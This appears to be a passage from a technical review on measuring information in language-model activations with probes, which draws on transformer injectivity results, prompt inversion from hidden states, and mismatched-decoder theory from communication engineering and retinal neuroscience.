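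| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 3.17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |

Pimentel and colleagues blame the finite training sets, which left the BERT probes further from the true probabilities than the fastText probes. Training set size can't be the whole explanation, because Finnish had far more data than Marathi, though Marathi's estimate is noisy because its test set had 412 words. By the inequality, any lower bound for fastText is also a lower bound for BERT, so the Turkish BERT vectors carry at least 2.80 bits, rather than the 2.67 estimated with their own probe.

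Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) pointed out in a reply, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, that a probe can reach a low loss either because the vectors carry a lot of information or because the probe fits the true probabilities well. If a trained and an untrained network each give every input different activations, both networks' activations carry the same information, so any difference in loss between their probes comes entirely from the fit.

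### Why different prompts give different activations

Five years later, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved uniqueness for decoder-only transformers, the standard design for language models, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. ("Injective" means that different inputs never give the same output.) The theorem has several conditions:

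- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every component is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that common activation functions such as GELU have.
- The initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Under these conditions, any two different prompts give different final-layer activations at their last tokens, with probability one.

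The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' last-token activations as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Finding one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in length or in the last token, the network can pass on the last token's vector and position. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of making the distance zero for a given pair of prompts, and because there are finitely many pairs, they have zero probability of doing so for any pair. Outside a set with no volume, a gradient-descent step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but does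 not flatten it to zero volume, so training doesn't make two prompts' activations identical either.

Someone could still build a model in which different inputs produce the same activations. For example, if two vocabulary items have exactly the same vector, swapping one for the other leaves the activations unchanged.

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in real models by comparing the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other text, which gave about 5 billion pairs. They found none in any model or layer. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, far above the collision threshold of one millionth. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added every possible next token to each, and compared the results. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions. The prompts tested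 are still a tiny share of all possible prompts.

Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from activations with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the model's weights and the activations at every position of one layer. The first position's activations depend only on the first token, so the algorithm tries candidate tokens until one reproduces them. It then finds each later token in the same way, using the tokens it has already recovered. It exactly recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour. The theorem implies that the last token's activations alone are enough to identify the prompt, but they leave an efficient way of doing this to future work.

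Later papers extend the theorem. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that the model's probabilities for the next token also identify the prompt. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) deals with steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The resulting activations almost surely don't match those of any prompt. Steering also shows why the equality requires A to depend on X alone. When Rubin and colleagues altered the activations of one sentence, the activations carried information about which sentence they had altered, but the text did not.

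### Rounding and noise

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the information is still present in the activations. This follows from the theorem if activations are exact real numbers, but computers round them. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) notes that a layer of d units with m possible levels each can carry at most d log₂ m bits. The 5,120 activations at one position of OLMo 3 32B, stored as 16-bit numbers, can therefore carry at most 81,920 bits. An arbitrary token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 16.6 bits, so some prompts of 5,000 tokens must produce identical activations at that position. Ordinary text is more predictable and takes fewer bits per token, and a label with a few possible values needs only a few bits.

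Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, tested how coarsely activations must be rounded before ordinary texts collide. Using 100,000 texts and models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families, von Strauss found no collisions at the models' usual 16-bit precision or after rounding the activations to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. A collision reduces the information about Y only if the two texts differ in their labels or label probabilities. Von Strauss also notes that the proof does not cover low-precision training or the clipping of large gradients, both of which are common.

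Repetitive prompts are more likely to collide. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, compared a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once more. If positional information fades with distance, the two last-token activations get arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, and eventually their difference is smaller than the rounding error. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) derives a related limit. The share of attention that any one token receives at position j is at most a constant divided by j, so the token's effect on later activations shrinks. Both results are consistent with the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, which guarantees that the distance is above zero but not that a computer can represent it.

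Noise has a similar effect to rounding. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) trained a decoder that reconstructed 94% of GPT-2 prompts exactly from clean activations. After Bell added noise designed to hide the prompt, the decoder reconstructed none exactly. The noise removes information, but the decoder's failure doesn't show that none is left, since exact reconstruction is a demanding test.

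Even without added noise, recovering a long text from the activations at one position is hard. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained decoders to reconstruct a text from the last token's activations alone. With a Llama model of about a billion parameters, a decoder identified 34.8% of the tokens in 16-token texts but only 5.3% in 512-token texts. With small transformers that Badger built, decoders identified 5.0% of the tokens in 512-token texts when the transformer had been trained on next-token prediction and 4.7% when it was untrained.

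Badger concludes that language models' activations usually contain little information about the input. A decoder's poor performance does not establish this for information in Shannon's sense, but Badger's working definition counts only what a decoder can learn to recover with limited computing, about 96 hours on a V100 graphics processor. Badger also accepts that the texts in any finite collection almost certainly all have different activations. The results are therefore compatible with the theorem, and they show how little of the information it guarantees a decoder may recover in practice.

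### Continuous inputs and binned estimates

Text is discrete, but physical quantities such as sound pressure are continuous, and for continuous inputs the information can be infinite. Suppose X is a random real number between 0 and 1, and A is a single unit that computes 2X. A determines every binary digit of X, and each digit adds 1 bit, so I(X;A) is infinite. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) reports the same result for continuous inputs to networks with many common activation functions. The information about a label Y stays finite because it cannot exceed H(Y).

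Several studies of how networks learn plotted I(X;A) during training and reported a long decline, which they called compression. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the true value could not have declined in these networks. With continuous inputs it was infinite throughout, and with discrete inputs it always equalled H(X), for all but a negligible set of weights. The reported decline came from the estimation method, which sorted each unit's activations into bins before counting. When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the calculation with 4,096 equally likely inputs and made the bins smaller, the estimates approached 12 bits, the entropy of the input, at every stage of training.

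The binned estimates were tracking how closely the activations clustered, not how much information they carried. During training, the activations for inputs of the same class moved closer together, so more of them fell into the same bin.

In a network whose units can only be on or off, no binning is needed, and I(X;A) is the entropy of the on/off patterns. Estimating this entropy still takes a lot of data. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) tested the usual counting method on 1,000 samples of random on/off patterns. The estimates began to fall below the true value at about eight units, and they cannot exceed log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, however many units there are.

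### Single positions and averages

Researchers often probe one position rather than a whole layer, and the information available to the probe depends on the position they choose. For example, "love" is a noun in "Love is blind" and a verb in "Love thy neighbour". A decoder-only model computes the activations at that position from "Love" alone, so they are identical for the two sentences in every layer, and no probe there can tell the noun from the verb. The last token's activations can carry information about the whole sentence, and so can BERT's vector for "love", because BERT also uses the words that follow.

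Averaging over positions may also destroy information. Different vectors can have the same average, just as 1 and 3 have the same average as 2 and 2, so unique vectors do not guarantee unique averages. If a network's first vectors depend only on the words, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average. Pimentel and colleagues averaged BERT's vectors over the fragments of each word, and their uniqueness assumption does not cover this step.

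Across layers, the data processing inequality applies only to all positions jointly, so a single position can still gain information through attention. Most of the gain in information about the prompt may happen very early. Before the first layer, the last position holds only its own token and perhaps its place in the sequence. In the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues, one attention head is enough to copy a differing token to the last position, so a single layer can make that position's activations unique. In their tests, the last-token activations were already distinct after the first layer, although the closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was only 0.001 apart. A position can also gain information later if new information enters partway through the network, as it did when Rubin and colleagues altered the activations.

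### Why probes can improve with depth

Probe accuracy often rises over many layers, long after the activations at the last position have become unique to each input, probably because later layers put the information into a form that the probe can use. Suppose a single unit's activation a takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four equally likely inputs, with labels 0, 1, 1 and 0. A linear probe on one unit can only set a threshold, and the best threshold gets three of the four labels right. If the next layer computes (a − 2.5)², the four values become 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25, and a threshold of 1 gets every label right. Both layers carry 1 bit of information about the label, but information about the input falls from 2 bits to 1 because the second layer no longer distinguishes the two inputs within each class.

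The addition experiment by Baeumel and colleagues fits this explanation. The equals sign comes after both numbers, so if its activations are unique for each problem, they determine every digit of the sum. This would be true even in the models that write one digit at a time, where the probes failed on the tens and hundreds digits. The models that produce the whole sum as one token would then differ from these in how they encode the sum, and the probe results are still good evidence of that difference.

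Deeper layers can also make a property easier to learn from few examples. Goldfeld and colleagues found that inputs of the same class form tighter clusters in deeper layers. A probe trained on some members of a tight cluster is more likely to classify the others correctly, so its held-out accuracy can rise even if the information about the label stays the same.

The change can go the other way for distinctions the network uses less. *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity* (2025) reports that in a Llama-type model, the internal vectors for similar tokens often overlapped in the deeper layers, which makes them hard for a classifier to separate. The inequality allows information to be lost here, and rounding could cause such a loss. But the vectors could also overlap in this way while each token still had a distinct vector, and then no information would be lost.

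## Mismatched decoders and what they lose

When activations determine the label but a probe predicts it badly, the probe is failing to use information they contain. Communication engineers and neuroscientists measure this kind of failure in bits by comparing a decoder that uses the true probabilities with one that uses the wrong ones on the same data. A single adjustment recovers the loss if the decoder is only overconfident or underconfident, but it can't help if the decoder puts the wrong weights on the activations.

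### Communication with a wrong decoding rule

Merhav, Kaplan and colleagues (1994), in *On Information Rates for Mismatched Decoders*, studied a sender who transmits over a noisy channel to a receiver with a fixed decoding rule. Sender and receiver agree in advance on a list of permitted symbol sequences, called codewords. The sender transmits one of them, and the channel turns each symbol y into a received value a with probability p(a|y). The ideal receiver multiplies the probabilities p(a|y) along each codeword and picks the codeword with the highest product. A mismatched receiver does the same with different numbers, q(a|y). For example, a common decoder chip works in whole numbers and assumes plain Gaussian noise, but engineers also use it on channels with fading or jamming.

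By Shannon's theorem, an ideal receiver can reliably tell apart up to about 2^(nI(Y;A)) codewords of n symbols each. A mismatched receiver may have a lower limit. With both limits written as powers of 2, the difference between their exponents, divided by n, is the mismatched receiver's loss in bits per symbol.

A receiver can use the wrong probabilities for a channel and still lose nothing. In one of Merhav and colleagues' examples, the channel sometimes flips a bit and sometimes erases it. Wrong probabilities for flips and erasures do no harm as long as they make a bit more likely to arrive intact than flipped. The receiver still picks the codeword that differs from the received bits in the fewest places, and the erasures don't favour any codeword. If the probabilities make a flip more likely than intact arrival, the rate that Merhav and colleagues calculate drops to zero.

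### Neurons treated as independent

Neuroscientists took up mismatched decoding because a brain may not know the joint statistics of its own neurons. Learning p(a|y) for even a modest group takes an impractical amount of data. It is much easier to learn how each neuron responds on its own and multiply:

q(a|y) = p(a₁|y) p(a₂|y) … p(a_N|y)

This is correct only if the neurons are independent once the stimulus is known, and many are not. Two neighbouring cells in the retina may receive the same random fluctuation from a third cell, so their responses vary together across repeated presentations of the same stimulus. Neuroscientists call this noise correlation.

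A decoder that multiplies the neurons' individual response probabilities still receives their joint responses, but its model ignores the correlations between them. *Information loss associated with imperfect observation and mismatched decoding* (Oizumi, Okada and Amari, 2011) distinguishes this from a case in which later neurons never receive the joint responses. A probe usually has only the first problem, since it receives every activation at its position.

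Nirenberg and Latham proposed measuring the cost of ignoring noise correlations by

ΔI = Σ p(y,a) log₂ [ p(y|a) / q(y|a) ]

where q(y|a) comes from applying Bayes' rule to q(a|y) and the true frequencies of the stimuli. ΔI is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's. It is zero only if the two agree on every response that actually occurs.

Suppose two neurons respond to two equally likely stimuli. Each neuron fires half the time in response to the first stimulus and never in response to the second, and the two always fire or stay silent together. When both are silent, the true probability of the first stimulus is 1/3. A decoder that treats the neurons as independent puts the chance of a double silence under the first stimulus at 1/4 instead of 1/2, so it gives that stimulus a probability of 1/5. ΔI is 0.053 bits, out of the 0.311 bits that the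 pair carries about the stimulus.

Now suppose that exactly one of the two neurons fires whenever the first stimulus appears. Both neurons are then silent only for the second stimulus, so the pair carries the full 1 bit. When both are silent, the independent decoder still gives the first stimulus a probability of 1/5. ΔI is 0.161 bits, although the stimulus it rates most likely is always the correct one.

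### A loss larger than the information

In 2003 Schneidman, Bialek and Berry argued that ΔI could not be a loss of information, because it can be larger than the information the neurons carry. This can happen when units are duplicated. Suppose one unit copies a balanced label with 10% errors, so that it carries 0.531 bits, and other units copy the first one exactly. The copies add no information, but the independent decoder counts each one as new evidence. With two identical units, it gives its answer odds of 81 to 1 when the true odds are 9 to 1, and I − ΔI is 0.35 bits. With three units, I − ΔI is 0.05 bits. With four, ΔI is 0.80 bits, so the decoder seems to have lost more than the 0.531 bits the units carry, even though it still gives the right answer 90% of the time.

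ΔI can even be infinite, if a decoder assigns zero probability to something that happens. Schneidman and colleagues said that a Kullback–Leibler divergence measures inefficiency in coding. It is the average number of extra binary digits needed to write down the stimulus with a code designed for the wrong probabilities. They also pointed out that a decoder can ignore correlations by ignoring the neurons and relying only on how common each stimulus is. That decoder loses exactly I(Y;A), which is sometimes less than ΔI.

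Their other objection was that ΔI can be zero when correlations matter a great deal. Suppose there are three equally likely stimuli, numbered 1 to 3, and two neurons that can each give response 1, 2 or 3. For each stimulus, the neurons give the two responses other than the stimulus's own number, in either order. Together they identify the stimulus, which is 1.585 bits of information. Each neuron alone rules out one stimulus and carries 0.585 bits, so the pair carries 0.415 bits more than the sum of what each carries alone. The independent decoder assigns some probability to the two neurons giving the same response, which never happens, but it identifies the stimulus correctly from every response that does occur, so ΔI is zero.

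Schneidman and colleagues regarded this as a failure to detect an important correlation. Latham and Nirenberg used an equivalent example to make the opposite point, that a decoder doesn't need to know about the correlation. Both are correct, because Schneidman and colleagues were addressing how much information the joint responses encode, while Latham and Nirenberg were addressing what a decoder has to know to read them.

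### Tempered decoders

Latham and Nirenberg answered the first objection in 2005 using codewords from communication theory. A receiver picks the codeword with the highest product of q(a|y). Raising every q(a|y) to the same positive power β keeps the products in the same order, so the receiver makes the same choices. A correct measure of loss must therefore not depend on β, but ΔI does, because raising q to a power changes the decoder's confidence.

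The measure that follows from counting codewords uses the most favourable power:

I*(β) = Σ p(y,a) log₂ [ q(a|y)^β / Σ p(y′) q(a|y′)^β ]

Here the inner sum runs over every possible label y′. I* is the largest value of this expression over all β ≥ 0, and the loss is I(Y;A) − I*. Setting β to 1 gives I(Y;A) − ΔI. Setting β to 0 makes the decoder ignore the responses, so the expression is zero. Since I* is at least as large as both values, the loss can't exceed ΔI or I(Y;A). So Schneidman and colleagues were right that ΔI is not itself the loss, but Latham and Nirenberg could still use it as an upper bound.

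Adjusting the power in this way is called tempering. With the two neurons that always fire together, β = 1/2 turns the assumed 1/4 into the true 1/2, and the loss is zero. Four identical units need β = 1/4. With the two neurons that never fire together, the decoder's probability for the second stimulus is too low, but it approaches 1 as β grows. In all three cases ΔI is positive, but tempering recovers all the information.

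Oizumi, Ishii and colleagues (2008), in a paper on how simple the brain's decoding could be, showed that the difference grows with the number of neurons. They considered N neurons with Gaussian noise that respond equally strongly to a small change in the stimulus, with the same correlation c between every pair. The independent decoder adds up the responses with equal weights. These are also the optimal weights, so I* equals I and nothing is lost. The older estimate, as a share of the true information, works out as

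(I − ΔI) / I = 1 − c²(N − 1)²

With a correlation of only 0.01, this figure is 75% for 51 neurons, zero for 101 and −300% for 201. The earlier result that the loss is at most 11% for pairs of retinal cells still holds, because ΔI is an upper bound on the loss. For large populations, however, a high ΔI is weak evidence of how much a decoder actually loses.

Oizumi and colleagues then applied I* to seven cells in a salamander's retina, recorded during 45 showings of a 200-second natural movie. They cut the movie into clips and measured how well the responses identified the clip. With 10-second clips, the independent decoder recovered more than 90% of the information from pairs of cells but only about 60% from all seven, which suggests that correlations matter in larger groups. With 100-millisecond clips, it recovered more than 90% even from all seven.

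The long clips had created much of the correlation. A 10-second clip contains many scenes, and cells that respond to the same scenes become active and fall silent together, even if their random noise is independent. An analysis that treats the whole clip as one unchanging stimulus counts this shared activity as noise correlation. Oizumi and colleagues reproduced the effect with two simulated cells that fired independently at changing rates. The independent decoder recovered none of the information with 1-second clips and almost all of it with half-second clips.

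The situation is similar for probes on language models, whose activations don't vary for a fixed input. Any correlation between units that remains for a fixed label therefore comes from differences between the inputs that share the label. If the label is "true statement", for example, two units that both respond to chemistry will rise and fall together across the true statements. A narrower label or a different mix of topics would change the correlation, and so change how much information a decoder loses by ignoring it.

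### The probe as a mismatched decoder

Pimentel and colleagues split a probe's cross-entropy loss L into the true conditional entropy H(Y|A) and an excess. The excess has the same formula as ΔI, with the probe's probabilities in place of the independent decoder's. Any probe whose probabilities differ from the true ones is therefore a mismatched decoder, and the lower bound on information that its loss provides, H(Y) − L, equals I − ΔI. The bound is negative when ΔI exceeds I. A probe that assigns 99.99% probability to every answer it gives but is right only 90% of the time is overconfident, as is the decoder that treats four copies as four independent pieces of evidence.

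The probe's overconfidence can be corrected in the same way. Machine-learning researchers often recalibrate a classifier by temperature scaling. They divide the classifier's label scores, WA + b in a linear probe, by a number T, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. They choose the T that gives the lowest loss on held-out examples. This replaces q(y|a) with a quantity proportional to q(y|a) to the power 1/T, and the most probable label stays the same. Raising T until the probe's confidence falls from 99.99% to 90% would raise the bound from below zero to 0.531 bits.

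Temperature scaling coincides with tempering, with β = 1/T, if all labels are equally common. If they are not, tempering applies the power to the evidence from the activations and leaves the label frequencies alone:

tempered probability ∝ p(y) [ q(y|a) / p(y) ]^β

At β = 0 this gives the label frequencies, and the loss is H(Y). A very high temperature instead gives every label the same probability. If there are two labels and one makes up 90% of the examples, the loss is then 1 bit, although H(Y) is only 0.469 bits. So to calculate I* for a probe with uneven labels, a researcher has to divide the probe's probabilities by the label frequencies before applying the power.

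A probe recalibrated by either method is still a probe, so its loss on fresh test examples gives a valid lower bound on I(Y;A). Recalibration fits only one number, so it needs little data. The information lost to the mismatch, I(Y;A) − I*, remains unknown because I(Y;A) is unknown. Neuroscientists can calculate it for a few cells if they have enough repeated trials to estimate p(a|y), but a language model's layer has thousands of activations, too many for that estimate.

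### Mistakes that tempering cannot correct

Even an estimate based on I* can overstate how much information a decoder loses. Engineers call I* the generalized mutual information, and Merhav and colleagues showed that it never exceeds another achievable rate, the LM rate. According to *Mismatched Decoding* (2013), the LM rate can be strictly higher, even when each rate is calculated with its own best symbol frequencies.

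The reason is again that some changes to q(a|y) don't affect the receiver's choices. Latham and Nirenberg's calculation assumes codewords whose symbols are drawn independently, so one codeword may contain more of a certain symbol than another. Suppose instead that every codeword contains each symbol the same number of times. Multiplying q(a|y) by a separate constant for each symbol then changes the products for all the codewords by the same factor, so the receiver picks the same codeword as before. Tempering alone can't remove these constants, but the LM rate allows for them by adding an adjustable offset for each symbol.

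In one of Merhav and colleagues' examples, a receiver compares the received values with each codeword at full strength, although the signal has arrived weaker. If all codewords have the same total energy, the closest codeword is still the one that overlaps most with the received signal, so the receiver loses nothing by assuming the wrong strength. Yet the generalized mutual information is lower for this receiver than for one that uses the correct strength, and the gap grows as the signal gets weaker.

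For a linear probe, tempering multiplies W and b by the same number, and an offset changes b alone. Take a single unit that copies a balanced label with 10% errors, so the true odds of label 1 are 9 to 1 when the unit is on and 1 to 9 when it is off. Suppose a probe has the right W but the wrong b, and all its odds are nine times too high:

| Probe | Probability of label 1, unit on | Probability of label 1, unit off | H(Y) − L |
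|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 98.8% | 50% | 0.174 bits |
| Tempered, β = 1/2 | 90% | 50% | 0.266 bits |
| Corrected by an offset | 90% | 10% | 0.531 bits |

Half of the information is lost under the tempered measure, although adjusting one constant would recover it. The original probe's output still shows whether the unit is on or off, so a person who knew how to reinterpret the two outputs could get all 0.531 bits from them. I* measures how much information a decoder's probabilities give when they are taken at face value, except for their overall confidence. The mutual information between the label and the probe's output can be higher than I*.

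*Mismatched Decoding* mentions several examples in which more cleverly structured codes let the same receiver exceed even the LM rate. For a probe that classifies one input at a time, such codes matter less than whether its weights are right.

### Weights that ignore correlations

An example with two activations shows how much a probe can lose by using bad weights. Suppose labels 0 and 1 are equally common, and each activation has Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. The noise in the two activations has a correlation of 0.9. The first activation is 2 higher on average for label 1 than for label 0, and the second has the same average for both.

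The independent decoder gives the second activation no weight because its distribution is the same for both labels. It sets a threshold on the first activation halfway between the two means, one standard deviation from each, and is right 84.1% of the time.

The second activation is still useful because it reveals most of the noise in the first. Subtracting 0.9 times the second from the first keeps the difference between the label means at 2 but reduces the noise variance from 1 to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The means are then 4.59 standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them is right 98.9% of the time. If the noise is Gaussian and has the same distribution for both labels, no decoder can do better.

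The two activations carry about 0.96 bits of information, and the independent decoder recovers about 0.49 bits. Tempering doesn't help because the decoder is neither overconfident nor too cautious. Its probabilities are exactly right for someone who sees only the first activation, so ΔI here is a real loss of about 0.47 bits.

For any weights w, a general formula gives the distance between the labels in standard deviations:

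d = wᵀΔμ / √(wᵀCw)

The accuracy is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below d/2. The best weights are C⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the means and C is the covariance matrix of the activations within a label. An independent decoder uses the same formula but sets every off-diagonal entry of C to zero.

What it loses depends on the direction of the difference. With the same variances, the same correlation of 0.9 and a mean difference of the same length, the accuracies are:

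| Difference between the means | Optimal linear decoder | Decoder that ignores the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 98.9% | 84.1% |
| (1.41, 1.41) | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| (1.41, −1.41) | 99.9% | 99.9% |

In the second row, the noise tends to push both activations in the direction that separates the labels, so no decoder does very well. A decoder that ignores the correlation does as well there as one that accounts for it. In the third row, the noise mostly cancels when a decoder subtracts one activation from the other. So a strong correlation is not enough to show that a simple probe is losing information.

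The simplest linear probes often work like the independent decoder. A difference-of-means probe averages the activations for each label and uses the difference between the two averages as its weights, so w = Δμ. It ignores correlations between activations and treats them all as equally noisy. Dividing each weight by the variance of its activation gives the independent decoder. The full covariance correction, w = C⁻¹Δμ, gives linear discriminant analysis. In the first row of the table, the uncorrected probe would score 84.1% and the fully corrected one 98.9%, although both are linear and use the same activations.

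The correction needs a lot of data because the covariance matrix for 5,120 activations has about 13 million different entries. With only a few hundred examples, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so a researcher must simplify or regularize it before inverting it. An uncorrected probe can then do better on new examples than a badly estimated correction. Logistic regression fits the weights directly, without estimating the matrix. Its weights can still reflect the correlations, since the fit can give a negative weight to an activation that only helps to cancel noise. But with few examples, it may also miss the best weights.

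Adding activations can even lower the independent decoder's score. If the mean difference is instead (2, 1), each activation is informative about the label on its own. The first activation alone still gives 84.1% accuracy. The independent decoder now uses both and scores 80.3%, because it treats their shared noise as independent. The optimal linear decoder scores 91.3%.

### Correlated cells in dim and bright light

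The same thing happened with real neurons. In *Ignoring correlated activity causes a failure of retinal population codes*, Ruda, Zylberberg and Field (2020) recorded from rat retinas with arrays of more than 500 electrodes at two light levels, one about as dim as moonlight and the other 10,000 times brighter. The cells' noise correlations were stronger and extended farther in dim light.

The stimulus was a flickering checkerboard, and the task was to reconstruct whether one square was black or white in each of six consecutive frames. Ruda and colleagues chose small groups of cells of one type, each containing a central cell over the square and its recorded neighbours. They fitted two models of how the cells respond to light. In the coupled model, a spike in one cell could change the firing of its neighbours, which reproduced the noise correlations. The independent model left out these connections.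 They inverted each model with Bayes' rule to estimate the stimulus from recordings they had not used for fitting.

In bright light, the coupled decoder obtained an average of 22% more information than the independent one across 55 groups from four retinas, close to the figures from earlier daylight studies. In dim light, it obtained 105% more across 37 groups from three retinas.

Ruda and colleagues also decoded the same square from the central cell alone. For each group, they repeated the comparison on 500 random subsamples of the trials and counted how often the single-cell decoder beat the independent decoder of the whole group. Averaged over the groups, it did so 83% of the time in dim light and 50% in bright light. Where the single cell did better, it provided 75% more information than the independent decoder in dim light and 19% more in bright light. They call this population failure.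 Both decoders used the same parameters for the central cell, so a poorer fit for the group does not explain the failure.

They attribute this to double counting of shared noise. A brief burst from one cell lowers the decoder's estimate of the square's brightness. If all the cell's neighbours fire too, an independent decoder lowers its estimate a lot, whereas a decoder that accounts for the correlations makes a smaller adjustment. In a second type of cell, with much weaker noise correlations, the coupled decoder's advantage was only about 3% in bright light and 4% in dim light. Single cells of this type also sometimes outperformed the group, but by less than 2% on average.

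The size of these effects depends partly on the models, which explained a little under 60% of the variance in the cells' firing rates. The coupled decoder is also somewhat mismatched, so its score doesn't measure the total information in the responses either. Some of the independent decoder's deficit may come from overconfidence, which tempering could have reduced. But the group's responses include those of the central cell, so they carry at least as much information about the stimulus as that cell's responses alone. Whenever the single-cell decoder did better, the group decoder had failed to use information in its input.

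## When a decoder extracts more than its training description contains

A mismatched decoder takes its rule from one distribution and its input from another. Eyherabide (2016), in *Neural Stochastic Codes, Encoding and Decoding*, showed that such a decoder can extract more information than there was in the data behind its rule. The data processing inequality limits the decoder to the information in its input, however little the training data contained.

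### Matched and mismatched use

Let Â be a description of the activations A, such as a noisy or rounded copy. A researcher trains a decoder on Â. Running it on new samples of Â is matched use, and running it on A is mismatched use. The information the decoder extracts in mismatched use need not equal I(Y;A) or I(Y;Â).

The following example uses a kind of noise from *Assessing the Relevance of Specific Response Features in the Neural Code*, which Eyherabide wrote with Inés Samengo in 2018. A single unit is low, middle or high, each for a third of the inputs. The property Y is absent when the unit is low and present otherwise. A therefore determines Y, and I(Y;A) is 0.918 bits, the full entropy of Y. The description Â confuses neighbouring levels. A low or high unit keeps its level half the time and becomes middle otherwise, while a middle unit becomes low, middle or high with equal probability.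 Out of 18 inputs, the average counts are:

| Value of Â | Property absent | Property present | Decoder's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 2 | Absent |
| Middle | 3 | 5 | Present |
| High | 0 | 5 | Present |

A decoder trained on Â gives the more common label in each row. When tested on Â, it is right for 13 of 18 inputs (72%), little better than the 67% from always answering "present". Â carries only 0.224 bits about the property. But the decoder answers "absent" for low and "present" for the rest, which is exactly the right rule for the original unit. On A, it makes no mistakes and extracts all 0.918 bits, about four times the information in Â.

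The two uses correspond to two different chains:

matched: Y → A → Â → Ŷ

mismatched: Y → A → Ŷ

The data processing inequality holds for both matched and mismatched use. In matched use, the decoder can't extract more than I(Y;Â), because its input is Â. In mismatched use, the decoder takes A as input, so the limit is I(Y;A). Â only influences the choice of decoding rule, as a probe's training examples influence its weights.

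A decoder can learn a perfect rule from a description that contains very little information about the label, because mutual information is an average per input and training uses many inputs. Suppose A is a perfect copy of a balanced label Y, and Â is that copy with 49% of its values flipped, so Â carries about 0.0003 bits about Y. With about 6,800 examples, a researcher has a 95% chance of finding that Â agrees with Y more often than not. The resulting rule is to output the input value, which extracts 1 bit when applied to A. This fails only when I(Y;Â) is exactly zero. Y then has the same probabilities for every value of Â, so a decoder built from those probabilities gives the same answer to every input.

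The decoder may also extract less from A than Â contains. Eyherabide considers a neuron that spikes at one of four phases of a 20-millisecond cycle, and a description that shifts each spike by one phase. Suppose label 0 produces phases 1 and 2, label 1 produces phases 3 and 4, and all four are equally common. After the shift, label 0 has phases 2 and 3, and label 1 has phases 4 and 1. The shift is reversible, so A and Â both carry 1 bit about the label. But a decoder trained on the shifted phases misclassifies the original phases 1 and 3, so it is right half the time for each label and extracts no information.

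### Three ways to remove a feature

Neuroscientists often deliberately create descriptions of neural responses that leave out a feature. To find out whether spike timing matters, for example, they remove it from the responses and measure how much information is lost. Eyherabide and Samengo distinguish three ways of removing a feature: applying a deterministic map, applying a random map, and changing the response distribution itself. The data processing inequality guarantees that I(Y;Â) is at most I(Y;A) for the first two, provided the map ignores the stimulus, but not for the third.

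A deterministic map applies a fixed rule to each response. If a researcher records the time of a neuron's first spike and its total number of spikes, the rule could replace every count with 1, discarding any information in the count that the timing doesn't reveal. Mismatched use may be impossible here, because a decoder built only from responses with a count of 1 has no rule for a response with two spikes.

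A random map changes each response at random, with probabilities that depend on the response but not on the stimulus. Eyherabide calls the result a stochastic code. For example, a researcher could keep the first-spike time and draw a new count at random, or swap counts among all trials with the same first-spike time, regardless of stimulus. Random maps are also a natural way to reduce the precision of spike times. A stochastic code may include responses that never occur in the original data, but it can't carry more information about the stimulus than the original responses do.

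Removing correlations requires the remaining procedure, because a single response has no correlation to delete. The researcher replaces the true distribution p(a|y) with one in which the units are independent for each stimulus. In an experiment, this usually means shuffling each neuron's responses among the trials with the same stimulus. But the shuffling uses the stimulus to decide which responses to mix, so Y can influence Â without going through A, and the data processing inequality no longer rules out a gain in information. For the earlier pair of neurons that always fire or stay silent together, shuffling makes it less common for both to be silent under the first stimulus and raises the information from 0.311 to 0.549 bits.

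The inequality does apply if some random map would have given the same result as the shuffling. This requires a single set of probabilities Q(â|a) that works for every stimulus:

p(â|y) = Σ p(a|y) Q(â|a)

The sum runs over all responses a. For a small set of responses, a computer can search for Q by linear programming. No such Q exists if Â carries more information than A. Eyherabide and Samengo also prove that a deterministic map cannot turn correlated responses into independent ones, and that Q may depend on the correlations it removes. So although a researcher can construct the shuffled distribution from the neurons' separate responses, they may need the joint responses to find out whether a random map could have produced it.

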